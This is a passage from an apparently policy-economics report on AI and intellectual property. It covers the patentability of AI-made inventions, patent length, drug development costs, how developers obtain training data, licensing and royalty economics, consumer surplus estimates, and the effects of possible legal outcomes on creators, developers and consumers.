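AI developers and their customers also want patents on AI techniques themselves. American courts apply a two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in Alice v. CLS Bank in 2014. They first ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* describes how courts drew this distinction in earlier cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed a claim to an improved manufacturing process that used a formula, but in 2010 it rejected a claim to a formula for hedging energy price risk.

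The Federal Circuit first applied the test to machine learning in April 2025, in Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and decide which programmes to broadcast where. The court held that using generic machine learning for a task people used to do by hand is not enough for a patent, even if nobody has used it for that task before. An improvement to the machine learning itself could still qualify.

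Five months later, a USPTO appeals panel that included the Office's director, John Squires, overturned a rejection in a case called Desjardins. The application covered a way to train a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones, which the panel considered a technical improvement. The Office has encouraged examiners to look for such improvements, and Quinn Emanuel sees some tension between that and the Recentive ruling. If the two conflict, the court's view prevails.

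Under Recentive, a hospital can use an ordinary model to plan its operating theatres without paying whoever first thought of doing so. That saves customers money and makes it harder for start-ups to own an application of AI. The developer of a better training method can seek a patent, but will often do better to keep the method secret, because with a patent it would have to publish the method and then find out whether rivals were using it inside their own data centres.

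### A higher bar for obviousness

Courts judge obviousness by what a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious before the filing date. As AI becomes standard equipment, this hypothetical person can do more. The Patent Act does not rule out a patent because of how the invention was made, so using AI does not in itself make an invention unpatentable. But if any competent researcher could have got the same answer by making the same request to an AI, the invention looks obvious regardless of how the applicant found it. Ryan Abbott, a law professor who led Thaler's legal campaign, has argued that this standard will rise as machines improve until almost everything is obvious.

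The protein is a difficult example because finding *some* protein that blocks the receptor may be routine, but nobody could have predicted this one. A chain of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible types, has about 10^130 possible sequences, and a model may suggest different ones every time. American courts have traditionally asked whether a chemist would have had a reason to arrive at the particular structure, so the researcher has a fair chance of a patent on her sequence.

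That patent would be narrow, though. In Amgen v. Sanofi in 2023, the Supreme Court rejected claims to a whole class of antibodies defined by what they did, because Amgen had described only 26 and left others to find the rest by trial and error. Likewise, the researcher can't claim every protein that blocks the receptor after finding ten, so a competitor can ask a model for a different one. The researcher might argue that anyone with a good model could now produce the whole class from her description, but that argument would help prove that her own protein was obvious.

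To prove obviousness with an AI model, a challenger would need one with no training data from after the filing date, since a newer model may have learned the answer from the patent. The court would also have to decide how many attempts are reasonable, because finding the protein once in ten attempts is much better evidence than finding it once in 10,000.

### Mass-generated disclosures

Anything made public before the filing date can count as prior art, the existing knowledge that examiners compare an application against. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a project that recombined the text of existing patents by computer and published the results, most of which made no sense. Models now write much better technical descriptions. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said experienced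 attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications in blind tests. If a usable description cost one cent, somebody could publish a million for $10,000.

Publishing a large number of ideas won't by itself block a patent. A publication can defeat a claim for lack of novelty only if it describes the same invention and enables a skilled reader to make it, though it need not prove that the invention works. A vague paragraph about a better battery would not meet this test. A list of protein sequences is more likely to, because laboratories can make many proteins from the sequence alone.

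A manufacturer could publish thousands of variations on its own product to stop rivals from patenting them. This would keep the field open to competitors and help buyers, but it could backfire in medicine. If a protein on such a list later looks like a promising cancer drug, nobody can patent the protein itself, so companies may be reluctant to pay for trials. A company could still patent a new medical use, but that gives weaker protection because doctors can often prescribe a copy of the drug that regulators approved for another use.

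American drug law offers some protection that doesn't depend on patents. For 12 years after approving a new biological drug, a category that includes most therapeutic proteins, the regulator can't approve a copy that relies on the original's trial data. A mass of published protein sequences would therefore do less damage to protein drugs than a similar mass of published designs would do to products such as new building materials, which need years of expensive testing and get no such protection.

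### Who gains from an AI-made invention

Suppose a company spends 10 on developing a new industrial coating with AI. If nobody else may sell it, the company earns 20 a year and buyers gain 10. If anyone may copy it, competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so the company earns nothing and buyers gain 40 a year. That 40 is made up of the 10 they gained before, the 20 that went to the company, and another 10 gained by new buyers who come in at the lower price.

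The table gives totals over 20 years, ignoring interest and the developer's ordinary fees. Under free copying, the company has the market to itself for six months before copies appear. Under secrecy, rivals need eight years to work out the formula.

| | Company | AI developer | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user owns the patent | 390 | 0 | 200 | 590 |
| The developer takes 20% of the earnings by contract | 310 | 80 | 200 | 590 |
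| Anyone may copy | 0 | 0 | 785 | 785 |
| The company keeps it secret | 150 | 0 | 560 | 710 |

Free copying gives the best result only because the head start is just long enough to recover the development cost. If the coating had cost 100 to develop, the company would lose 90 without a patent, so it would not develop the coating. With a patent, the company would develop it and the total would be 500.

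Secrecy does well in this example because the secret gets out after eight years. A process hidden inside a factory could bring in 20 a year for much longer than a patent lasts, and nobody else would learn from it. Rivals might also waste money repeating the same research. Secrecy also carries risks for a company that uses AI. Nixon Peabody warns that entering confidential material into a public tool can undermine trade-secret protection.

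A developer's share comes out of the company's earnings and, in this example, does not change the price of the coating. But it can still discourage expensive projects. If an invention would earn 400 and cost 350, a 20 percent share leaves only 320, so the company drops the project.

### Whether developers want a share of discoveries

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." At Davos she suggested that OpenAI might take a licence to a drug a customer discovered with its technology, according to The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*.

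After scientists and entrepreneurs reacted with alarm to the idea that OpenAI might take a stake in users' discoveries, the company's Kevin Weil said it was not doing so yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports his explanation that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships, and that any future deal would be negotiated with a company and would not affect individual users. Standard terms, such as Anthropic's for schools, still leave ownership of outputs with the customer.

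AI developers have a financial reason to seek a share of revenue from drugs invented with their models. According to *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), nine of the ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers at the end of September 2026, and each had paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year. A 1 percent royalty on a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would be $10 million, 100 times that minimum. But a drug company can refuse to pay a royalty and use another developer's model or an open-weight one. A developer is likely to get a share only if it offers something rivals lack, such as a better specialised model, its own laboratory or money for trials.

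AI developers can also profit from discoveries by making them themselves. Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026, for a reported $400 million in stock, and then Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee. In October it announced its own drug programmes. Its stock-market prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), describes a "molecular machine" discovered with Claude that might be useful for editing genes. When a developer's own scientists make a discovery, the developer can own the patent without a contract with a customer, though it still needs a human inventor. The developer also becomes a potential competitor of the drug companies that send it their confidential research.

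Even so, drug companies may keep most of the money. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026) argues that these companies own the scarce assets (laboratories, trial experience and private data, including records of failures) and can buy models from several developers at once. It cites AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese company CSPC, worth up to $5.33 billion, of which only $110 million, about 2 percent, was due upfront. The rest depends largely on how the drugs progress.

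### How long a patent needs to last

Ignoring interest, an inventor needs protection only until earnings cover the cost of the invention. An invention that costs 100 and earns 20 a year recovers its cost in five years. If AI cuts the cost to 10, six months are enough. Over the remaining 19.5 years of a 20-year patent, buyers pay the owner another 390 that wasn't needed as an incentive. In the coating example, they also lose 195 because the high price keeps some of them from buying.

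The cost of an invention has to include failed attempts. If each attempt costs 10 but only one in ten succeeds, the successful invention must earn 100 to cover all ten, and the inventor needs five years of patent protection again. AI therefore weakens the case for long patents much more if it also raises the success rate.

A long patent on a cheap invention can also start a wasteful race. In this example, twenty years of protection are worth 400. If each attempt costs 10 and all competitors have an equal chance of getting the patent, up to 40 companies can enter without expecting a loss. Together, 40 companies would spend 400 on an invention that one of them could have made for 10. Buyers would pay as much as before, and the companies would on average gain nothing. The waste would be smaller if the competitors came up with different useful inventions.

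Cutting every patent to six months would mean losing inventions with small markets. One that costs 10 and earns 1 a year needs ten years of protection to recover its cost. Treatments for rare diseases often have this problem. A patent office has no reliable way to predict what an invention will cost or earn. Shorter patents would also conflict with the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing and bars discrimination between fields of technology.

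A stricter obviousness test fits within those limits. Ideally, it would deny patents to inventions that cheap AI would have produced anyway and reserve them for inventions that need a long, risky investment. But obviousness legally depends on how hard an idea was to find, not how much it costs to prove that it works, so a stricter test could also deny patents to ideas that are easy to find but extremely expensive to test.

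### Why cheaper ideas may not make drugs cheap

Drugs are the clearest example. 刘 cites a Deloitte estimate, based on 20 large drug companies, that taking one drug from discovery to launch cost an average of $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before. If discovery accounted for a quarter of the 2025 cost and AI made it free, a company would still have to spend about $2 billion per drug. A drug that earns $500 million a year would recover that in four years, instead of a little over five without AI.

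The time it takes to develop a drug is just as hard to reduce. According to OpenAI, going from identifying a target to American approval takes 10 to 15 years on average. Mithril's founder used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and got from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but Anthropic expects the first human trial of a Mithril treatment no earlier than the end of 2028. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) put the failure rate of drug candidates in clinical trials at 90 percent, and they expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to require new data as well as better models.

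Drug companies usually apply for a patent before clinical trials begin, so testing uses up much of the 20-year patent term. If development takes 12 years after filing, the owner has eight years left to sell the drug without competition, although American law can add up to five. Shortening the patent because AI found the molecule quickly would leave the company less time to recover its spending on trials.

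This argument will weaken if AI also improves clinical trials. Vas Narasimhan, who heads Novartis, thinks new models could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight and raise the success rate from 8 to 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. A company would then need an average of 6.25 candidates for each approved drug, down from 12.5. If each candidate cost $100 million, the cost per approved drug would fall from $1.25 billion to $625 million. Faster development would also leave 12 or 13 years of the patent instead of eight, so companies would have more time to recover a smaller cost, at buyers' expense. 刘 cautions that the results so far, such as stronger binding and faster paperwork, do not show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in trials.

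## How AI developers adapt to different rules

In the bargaining examples so far, a developer could pay for the newspaper's archive or do without it. Real developers can also buy the material in another form, train on works that are free to use, make their own data, train abroad or hide what they used. These alternatives limit what a rightsholder can charge.

### Second-hand books and large archives

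The cheapest substitute for a book licence is a second-hand copy. Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California found that an Anthropic manager began licensing talks with publishers, let them lapse, and then emailed book distributors and retailers. According to Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026), the company bought tens of thousands of books at a time from dealers such as Better World Books. A contractor cut off the spines and scanned the pages. Harici's *Project Panama* reports a plan to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

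Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to court filings described in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026). The exact totals are secret. If it spent $30 million on three million books, each would have cost $10, compared with the $5,000 that Microsoft offered for a HarperCollins title. The money went to dealers and scanning companies rather than authors, who earn nothing from second-hand sales. Where courts follow Alsup, a publisher can't expect much more than $10 for the right to train on an ordinary book that is easy to find second-hand.

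Other AI companies seem to be buying books as well. *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a broker that supplies books to unnamed AI companies under secrecy agreements.

Licences make more sense for material that nobody can buy second-hand. The UK Government gives the example of Reddit, which stopped letting crawlers collect its posts without authorisation and then sold access to OpenAI and Google. Large developers can easily afford such deals. According to the government, worldwide sales of AI training datasets are £2.2 billion, about 1 percent of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024.

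### Training only on permitted data

A developer can also avoid licence fees by using works whose copyright has expired or whose owners let anyone use them. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, research papers, old books, wikis and computer code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of unlicensed text.

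| Model | Training text | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion tokens of permitted text | Beat Llama 1 and other comparable models on more than half of the tests |
| Comma v0.1-2T | The same text, used about twice (2 trillion tokens) | Competitive with Llama 2 and other comparable models |
| Qwen3 8B, for reference | 36 trillion tokens, not limited to permitted text | Better than the Comma models on most tests |

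The smaller-budget Comma model did especially well at programming and on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues link this weakness to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports in the training data. Most of this material is by people who will never negotiate a licence, so a rule that requires permission could deprive a model of it without earning its writers anything. None of the tests measured the models' writing quality, which Anthropic hoped to improve by buying books.

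In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections, keeping everything but the data constant. Models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, scored highest on most tests, but models trained on the permitted text scored highest on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science.

Permitted text can therefore be about as useful as unlicensed text in equal amounts, but there is much less of it. The researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens, and repetition helps less and less. Reaching Qwen3's 36 trillion with the same mixture would mean repeating those sources up to 288 times. The models that Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could build a leading model this way.

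The shortage is worse for other languages and for images. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than half a percent of the amount used to train Qwen3. Peukert mentions a public-domain collection of 12.4 million captioned images, while LAION's largest collection has about 5 billion. A developer could fill some of the gaps with licensed works, as the makers of the Dutch model GPT-NL do.

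### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can get more out of a small collection of text by using synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported in 2025 that a model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered about 24 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 29 percent for a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions. Rewriting doesn't remove the need for permission, though, because the developer still has to copy the original.

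Peukert warns that models can only recombine what they have already seen, and cites research in which models got worse when trained on other models' output, an effect called model collapse. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering the output and mixing it with human work. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic data out of their collection because it is unclear whether people can freely license text from a model trained on unlicensed works. If the text comes from a rival's model, the rival's terms may also forbid training on it.

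In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions written by people, raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. The company later said that the computing used to turn its base model into R1 cost $294,000, about as much as licensing 59 HarperCollins books.

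But that base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so the reinforcement learning built on human work. Reinforcement learning is also harder to use for fiction, because no program can reliably check whether a story is good. A developer that gets more of its progress from reinforcement learning will probably pay less for general text but still need current news, specialist facts and good prose.

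### Training abroad and disclosing less

Copyright law on training applies only in the country where the training takes place, so a developer can avoid a strict rule by renting computers in another country. The British government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. Staff in Britain still help to develop such models, and this work contributes about £2 billion a year to the economy. A developer can therefore train its models abroad without moving the rest of its work.

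British companies produced about 11 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, 3 percent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Copyright probably contributed to this decline, but energy costs and a shortage of computing power may have too. In a survey, about a third of British AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. They mostly cited funding and access to a larger market, and only a little over 10 percent mentioned regulation of any kind. Small companies that adapt existing models to local data may find it hardest to train abroad.

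Developers lose almost nothing by keeping their training data secret, and secrecy makes it harder for owners to sue. Anthropic wrote in an internal document about its book scanning, "We don’t want it to be known that we are working on this," and the public learned of it through a lawsuit. Secrecy often keeps owners from knowing whether their work was used. In a survey cited by the British government, only 22 percent of artists had identified their work as used for AI training, and 63 percent were unsure.

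Major developers scored an average of 58 out of 100 on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria between those years, so the fall may exaggerate the change in developers' behaviour. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose summaries of their training data, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

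### Who can still enter the market

The way a payment is calculated can affect competition more than the amount it raises. The table compares a fixed annual fee of $500 million with a royalty of 1 percent of revenue.

| | Annual revenue | The fixed fee | The 1% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $50 billion | 1% of revenue | $500 million |
| Start-up | $20 million | 25 times revenue | $200,000 |
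| Maker of a free open-weight model that sells support | $5 million | 100 times revenue | $50,000 |
| University that gives its model away | None | Unaffordable | Nothing |

The large developer pays the same either way, but it may prefer the fixed fee. If the fee keeps out rivals that would have taken 5 percent of its sales, the developer avoids losing $2.5 billion of revenue a year.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, argues in *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) that higher fixed costs would weaken competition between developers. Its European branch, CCIA Europe (2026), warns that rigid licensing would price European companies out of the market. CEPA's *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* argues that large companies can absorb the cost of complying, while start-ups such as Mistral depend on Europe's copyright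 exception. These are good arguments against fixed fees and thousands of separate negotiations, but they are much weaker against a percentage royalty, which Mistral's chief executive has proposed.

New rules can also protect established developers that trained their models before the rules changed. If only new training requires a licence, these developers can keep selling models built on free data while newcomers have to pay for the same works. Meta and Google have a further advantage because their terms of service let them train on material that users post. A royalty on sales of every model, old or new, would treat established developers and newcomers more equally.

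Universities would do badly in a licensing market without a research exception, since they rarely have the money or staff to negotiate. Peukert suggests letting non-commercial researchers use everything and charging a levy if somebody later sells a product based on their work. If a company turned a university's model into a product with annual sales of $10 million, a 3 percent levy would bring in $300,000 a year. Somebody would have to trace which products came from research, and companies would have a reason to pay universities to train models for them.

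Makers of open-weight models would owe little under a percentage royalty, but they face other legal risks. They can't take back copies that people have downloaded, or add a filter to them after a court ruling. Those that also publish their training data, so that others can check and reuse it, take a greater risk. *The German Commons* notes that republishing web text without consent infringes copyright. Kandpal and colleagues point out that copyright complaints forced the removal of earlier open datasets. The law can therefore punish developers for publishing their data, while a developer that trains on the same data in secret goes unnoticed.

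### Whether lenient rules attract AI research and investment

*Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) examined 18,441 research articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014. Data mining made up a smaller share of research in countries where academics needed the rightsholder's consent. Among those countries, it was rarer where the rule of law was stronger. This supports the idea that copyright was the obstacle, because a restriction should matter most where people obey it. But the study covers academics, not companies, and its data end before generative AI and the EU's exception for research.

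*Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025) extends the comparison to companies. In a summary for CEPA, a think tank, Peukert reports that countries with permissive copyright produced 38 percent more AI patents and 32 percent more new AI companies each month than restrictive ones, after allowing for income, population and research spending. In his study for the European Parliament, he instead reports a difference in growth of about 0.5 percent and acknowledges that the effect of copyright is hard to separate from other differences between countries.

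American fair use is decades older than modern AI, and the United States has unusually deep venture capital markets, leading universities and the largest technology companies, advantages that Peukert's controls only partly capture. His grouping of countries is also debatable, since he counts the United Kingdom as permissive although its own government thinks the law effectively prevents companies from training general-purpose models there. China doesn't fit the pattern, since its law is stricter than Japan's but its AI sector is larger. Weak enforcement could explain this, in line with what Handke and colleagues found about the rule of law. Comparing the same countries before and after a legal change, such as Japan's in 2019, would give better evidence than comparing different countries.

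The economic forecasts used in lobbying are weaker still. In his Meta-funded paper for the Lisbon Council, Biga estimates that an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. He expects the present opt-out system to preserve €942 billion of that, or 79 percent, compared with a system in which developers need permission first. He assumes that requiring permission would slow AI down substantially, which is the main point in dispute.

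Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation*, which CCIA Europe has promoted, also estimates €1.2 trillion a year, but under the current rules, including opt-outs. If that is right, opt-outs don't cost Europe the €258 billion that Biga attributes to them. The €1.2 trillion comes from businesses using AI, which they can do with models trained outside the EU. The paper estimates a further €200 billion from producing AI in the EU. A strict training rule could reduce the €1.2 trillion only if it made models worse, more expensive or unavailable in Europe.

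Rightsholders have attacked similar forecasts for Britain. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises a review that criticises three of them for assuming that copyright holds AI back more than shortages of skills, computing power, energy and land. The agency represents copyright owners, but the survey of British start-ups also supports this criticism. CCIA commissioned research that asked developers and investors how copyright reform would affect investment, but those who want an exception have a reason to say they would invest more if they got one.

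### How developers manage an unclear law

Customers may hesitate to use AI if they could be sued over what it produces. Since late 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised many business customers to pay the legal costs and damages if a copyright owner sues over the normal use of their models. These promises usually don't cover consumers, and they come with conditions. Microsoft, for instance, requires customers to keep its safety filters on, and none of the four companies protects a customer who deliberately copies someone's work.

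A promise to pay claims is worth less if the company making it may not have the money. Microsoft could easily pay a claim of $5 million, but a start-up with $20 million of revenue might not survive three of them. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to buy from Microsoft even if the start-up's model is just as good. Open-weight models that people download for free usually come with no such promise.

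Legal uncertainty also affects how developers deal with investors. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and to disclose a loss that is reasonably possible. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers were reluctant to cover them. It also reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors, though one source put the amount much lower.

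A settlement replaces an unknown loss with a known one, which makes it easier to raise money. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the same month it announced the terms of its $1.5 billion settlement. But when a rich developer settles, an appeals court may never decide the legal question, so smaller companies still don't know whether their training is lawful. A start-up without such investors might have had to close before any court ruled on the same claim.

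## How much of the gains the rules could move

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about eight days of its current revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A 5 percent royalty on revenue at that rate would cost about $3.4 billion a year, more than twice the settlement.

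### The sums on one scale

OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to anonymous sources in a press report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Under the same royalty, OpenAI would pay $2.5 billion a year, bringing the total for the two developers to $5.9 billion.

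Their suppliers earn far more. The chip designer NVIDIA reported operating income of $77.5 billion, about 67% of its $115.8 billion revenue, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At that rate it earns $5.9 billion in about a week. The closest comparable figure for cloud companies is their capital spending, which Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Economy* (2026) puts at more than $700 billion a year for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together.

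The income of the creative industries is harder to measure, because official definitions often include software and so would count some AI developers as creators. According to trade bodies, whose figures are narrower, recorded music brought in about $30 billion worldwide in 2024, and American book publishing about $32 billion.

| | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's book settlement | 1.5 | One payment |
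| 5% royalty on OpenAI's revenue | 2.5 a year | Calculated |
| 5% royalty on Anthropic's revenue | 3.4 a year | Calculated |
| Recorded music, worldwide | about 30 a year | Revenue in 2024 |
| American book publishing | about 32 a year | Revenue in 2024 |
| OpenAI's revenue | about 50 a year | Press report |
| Anthropic's revenue | 68 a year | Latest quarter times four |
| NVIDIA's operating income | 310 a year | Latest quarter times four |
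| NVIDIA's revenue | 463 a year | Latest quarter times four |
| Capital spending of four technology companies | over 700 a year | Investor commentary |

The rows overlap, since developers pay cloud companies, which buy chips from NVIDIA.

For creators, $5.9 billion would be a lot of money, about a fifth of what recorded music earns worldwide. But musicians would have to share it with writers, photographers, filmmakers and everyone else whose work developers train on.

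It would also be large compared with the developers' profits. Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching its employees' donations. If the company couldn't raise its prices, a 5 percent royalty would take a third of that margin. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), which the royalty would increase by about 5 percent.

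### What AI is worth to consumers

None of these figures includes consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 and estimated the total in four steps:

1. They asked each person whether she would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500.
2. They fitted a curve to the answers, giving the share of users who would keep AI at each sum.
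3. They measured the area under the curve up to $500, which is the average value per user. It came to $124.50 a month.
4. They multiplied this by 115 million users and 12 months to get $172 billion a year.

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users.

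A minority of users accounts for most of the total. Half of all users would give up AI for about $11 a month. On a curve that fits both this median and the published average, roughly two thirds of the $124.50 comes from the part of users' valuations above $100, a level that fewer than three in ten users reach. Peukert says experiments of this kind pay out real money, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues classify their survey as a stated-preference study and warn that people may respond differently to hypothetical offers than to real ones.

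In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 objects to the $172 billion estimate because only about 6 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a subscription. This is weak evidence, because turning down a $20 plan when a free version is available shows only that a person values the upgrade at less than $20. The post's better objection is that people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It cites a review that found an average ratio of about seven to one between the two amounts across many goods, which would cut the estimate to about $25 billion. That correction is probably too large, since the ratio tends to be lower for ordinary products than for things like clean air.

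The estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also excludes what businesses gain and caps each person's value at $500 a month, even though 12 percent of respondents refused that amount.

### Whether the surplus is still ten times revenue

The claim that consumers gain more than ten times what the industry earns comes from 2024 figures. Collis multiplied 82.3 million American users by $98 a month to get a consumer surplus of $97 billion a year. His article with Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compares this with about $7 billion of American revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The 2026 paper's figures, a surplus of $172 billion and revenue of $14.2 billion, give a similar ratio of about 12 to 1. But the revenue figure is a July 2025 forecast and, as the paper describes it, leaves out sales to businesses.

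Revenue has since grown much faster than the surplus. Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in about $118 billion a year, so the $183 billion surplus is only about 1.6 times their revenue. That ratio is biased low because it compares American consumers' gains with worldwide sales, including sales to businesses. The full ratio could be well above 1.6, but the surveys can't show that it is still ten.

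The ratio of users' surplus to developers' earnings affects who would pay for a royalty. In Peukert's model, users bear about 91 percent of the loss from a small royalty if the ratio is 10, and about 60 percent if it is 1.6.

A royalty divides only what developers charge, but it can also change the much larger surplus that consumers get from AI by affecting its price, quality or availability. If a rule made AI 3 percent less valuable to American consumers, they would lose about $5.5 billion a year, nearly as much as a 5 percent royalty would collect from both developers worldwide. They would gain the same amount if payments to creators made AI 3 percent more valuable to them. A legislature would miss these effects if it compared only what developers pay with what creators receive.

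Businesses may react to higher prices more than Peukert's calibration assumes. In that calibration, doubling the price reduces use by about 1 percent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run price elasticities just above one. At that elasticity, a 5 percent price increase would cut use by slightly more than 5 percent, leaving customers' total spending almost unchanged.

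### Five legal outcomes

The table compares five possible outcomes with the situation in late 2026, when developers license some works, train on many others without permission, and let customers keep whatever rights exist in outputs. An asterisk means that a worked example or a published model supports the direction of change, and entries without one are judgements. Entries with an asterisk are still uncertain because the calculations depend on their assumptions.

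| Outcome | Creators | Large rightsholders | Leading developers | New entrants | Business customers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fair use, unowned outputs | Slightly down | Down* | Up* | Up | Mixed: cheaper AI, but anyone may copy their outputs* | Up, unless new work falls sharply* |
| Negotiated licences | Little change for most* | Up* | Down* | Down most* | Slightly down | Down* |
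| Statutory licence or levy | Up* | Mixed: payment for all, but no power to refuse | Slightly down*, with less legal risk | Slightly down* | Slightly down* | Slightly down, or up if payment brings new work* |
| Strong developer rights over outputs | Down* | Little change | Up* | Down | Down* | Down, unless imitation would stop new models* |
| Broad patents on AI-made inventions | Little change | Little change | Up if they invent or take a share* | Mixed: patents protect their inventions and block others | Up for inventors*, down for buyers* | Down for cheap inventions*, up for costly ones* |

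Several of these outcomes could occur together. A country could charge a levy on AI revenue, leave outputs unowned and grant broad patents.

Payments for training data are the easiest to estimate because they are a percentage of a known revenue. A levy of 1 to 7 percent, the range in the European proposals, would raise between $1.2 billion and $8.3 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI if it applied to all their sales. Negotiated fees might be lower, since most individual works are easy to replace, or much higher if courts let owners of the works block models that are already trained.

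Rules on imitation could shift more money. If competitors that trained on leading models' answers forced Anthropic and OpenAI to cut prices by a fifth, customers would save almost $24 billion a year at current levels of use, four times what the 5 percent royalty would raise. The one-fifth cut is an assumption, and it is smaller than the cut in the earlier distillation example, where the leader's price fell from $14 to $6.

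No comparable estimate exists for patents, because AI-made inventions have earned too little so far. The effect of patents on consumers also depends on how many of those inventions companies would have developed without them.

### Competition, computing costs and taxes

Ownership rules may matter little next to other forces, and this seems mostly true of training fees. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. A royalty of about 3.5 percent would have cost the company the same amount in the third quarter.

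Over longer periods, prices have fallen much further. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version of the 2025 paper, find that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. On these figures, 2.4 times as much money bought 21 times as much output each year, so the cost per unit fell by almost 90 percent a year. If prices fell as fast, a 5 percent royalty that developers passed on in full would mean customers reached any given price about nine days later. The delay would be longer for customers who always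 buy the newest model, because prices for the newest models fall more slowly.

Computing costs also matter more than any likely royalty. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. If NVIDIA cut its prices by 10 percent and sold the same number of chips, its customers would save about $46 billion a year, almost eight times the royalty.

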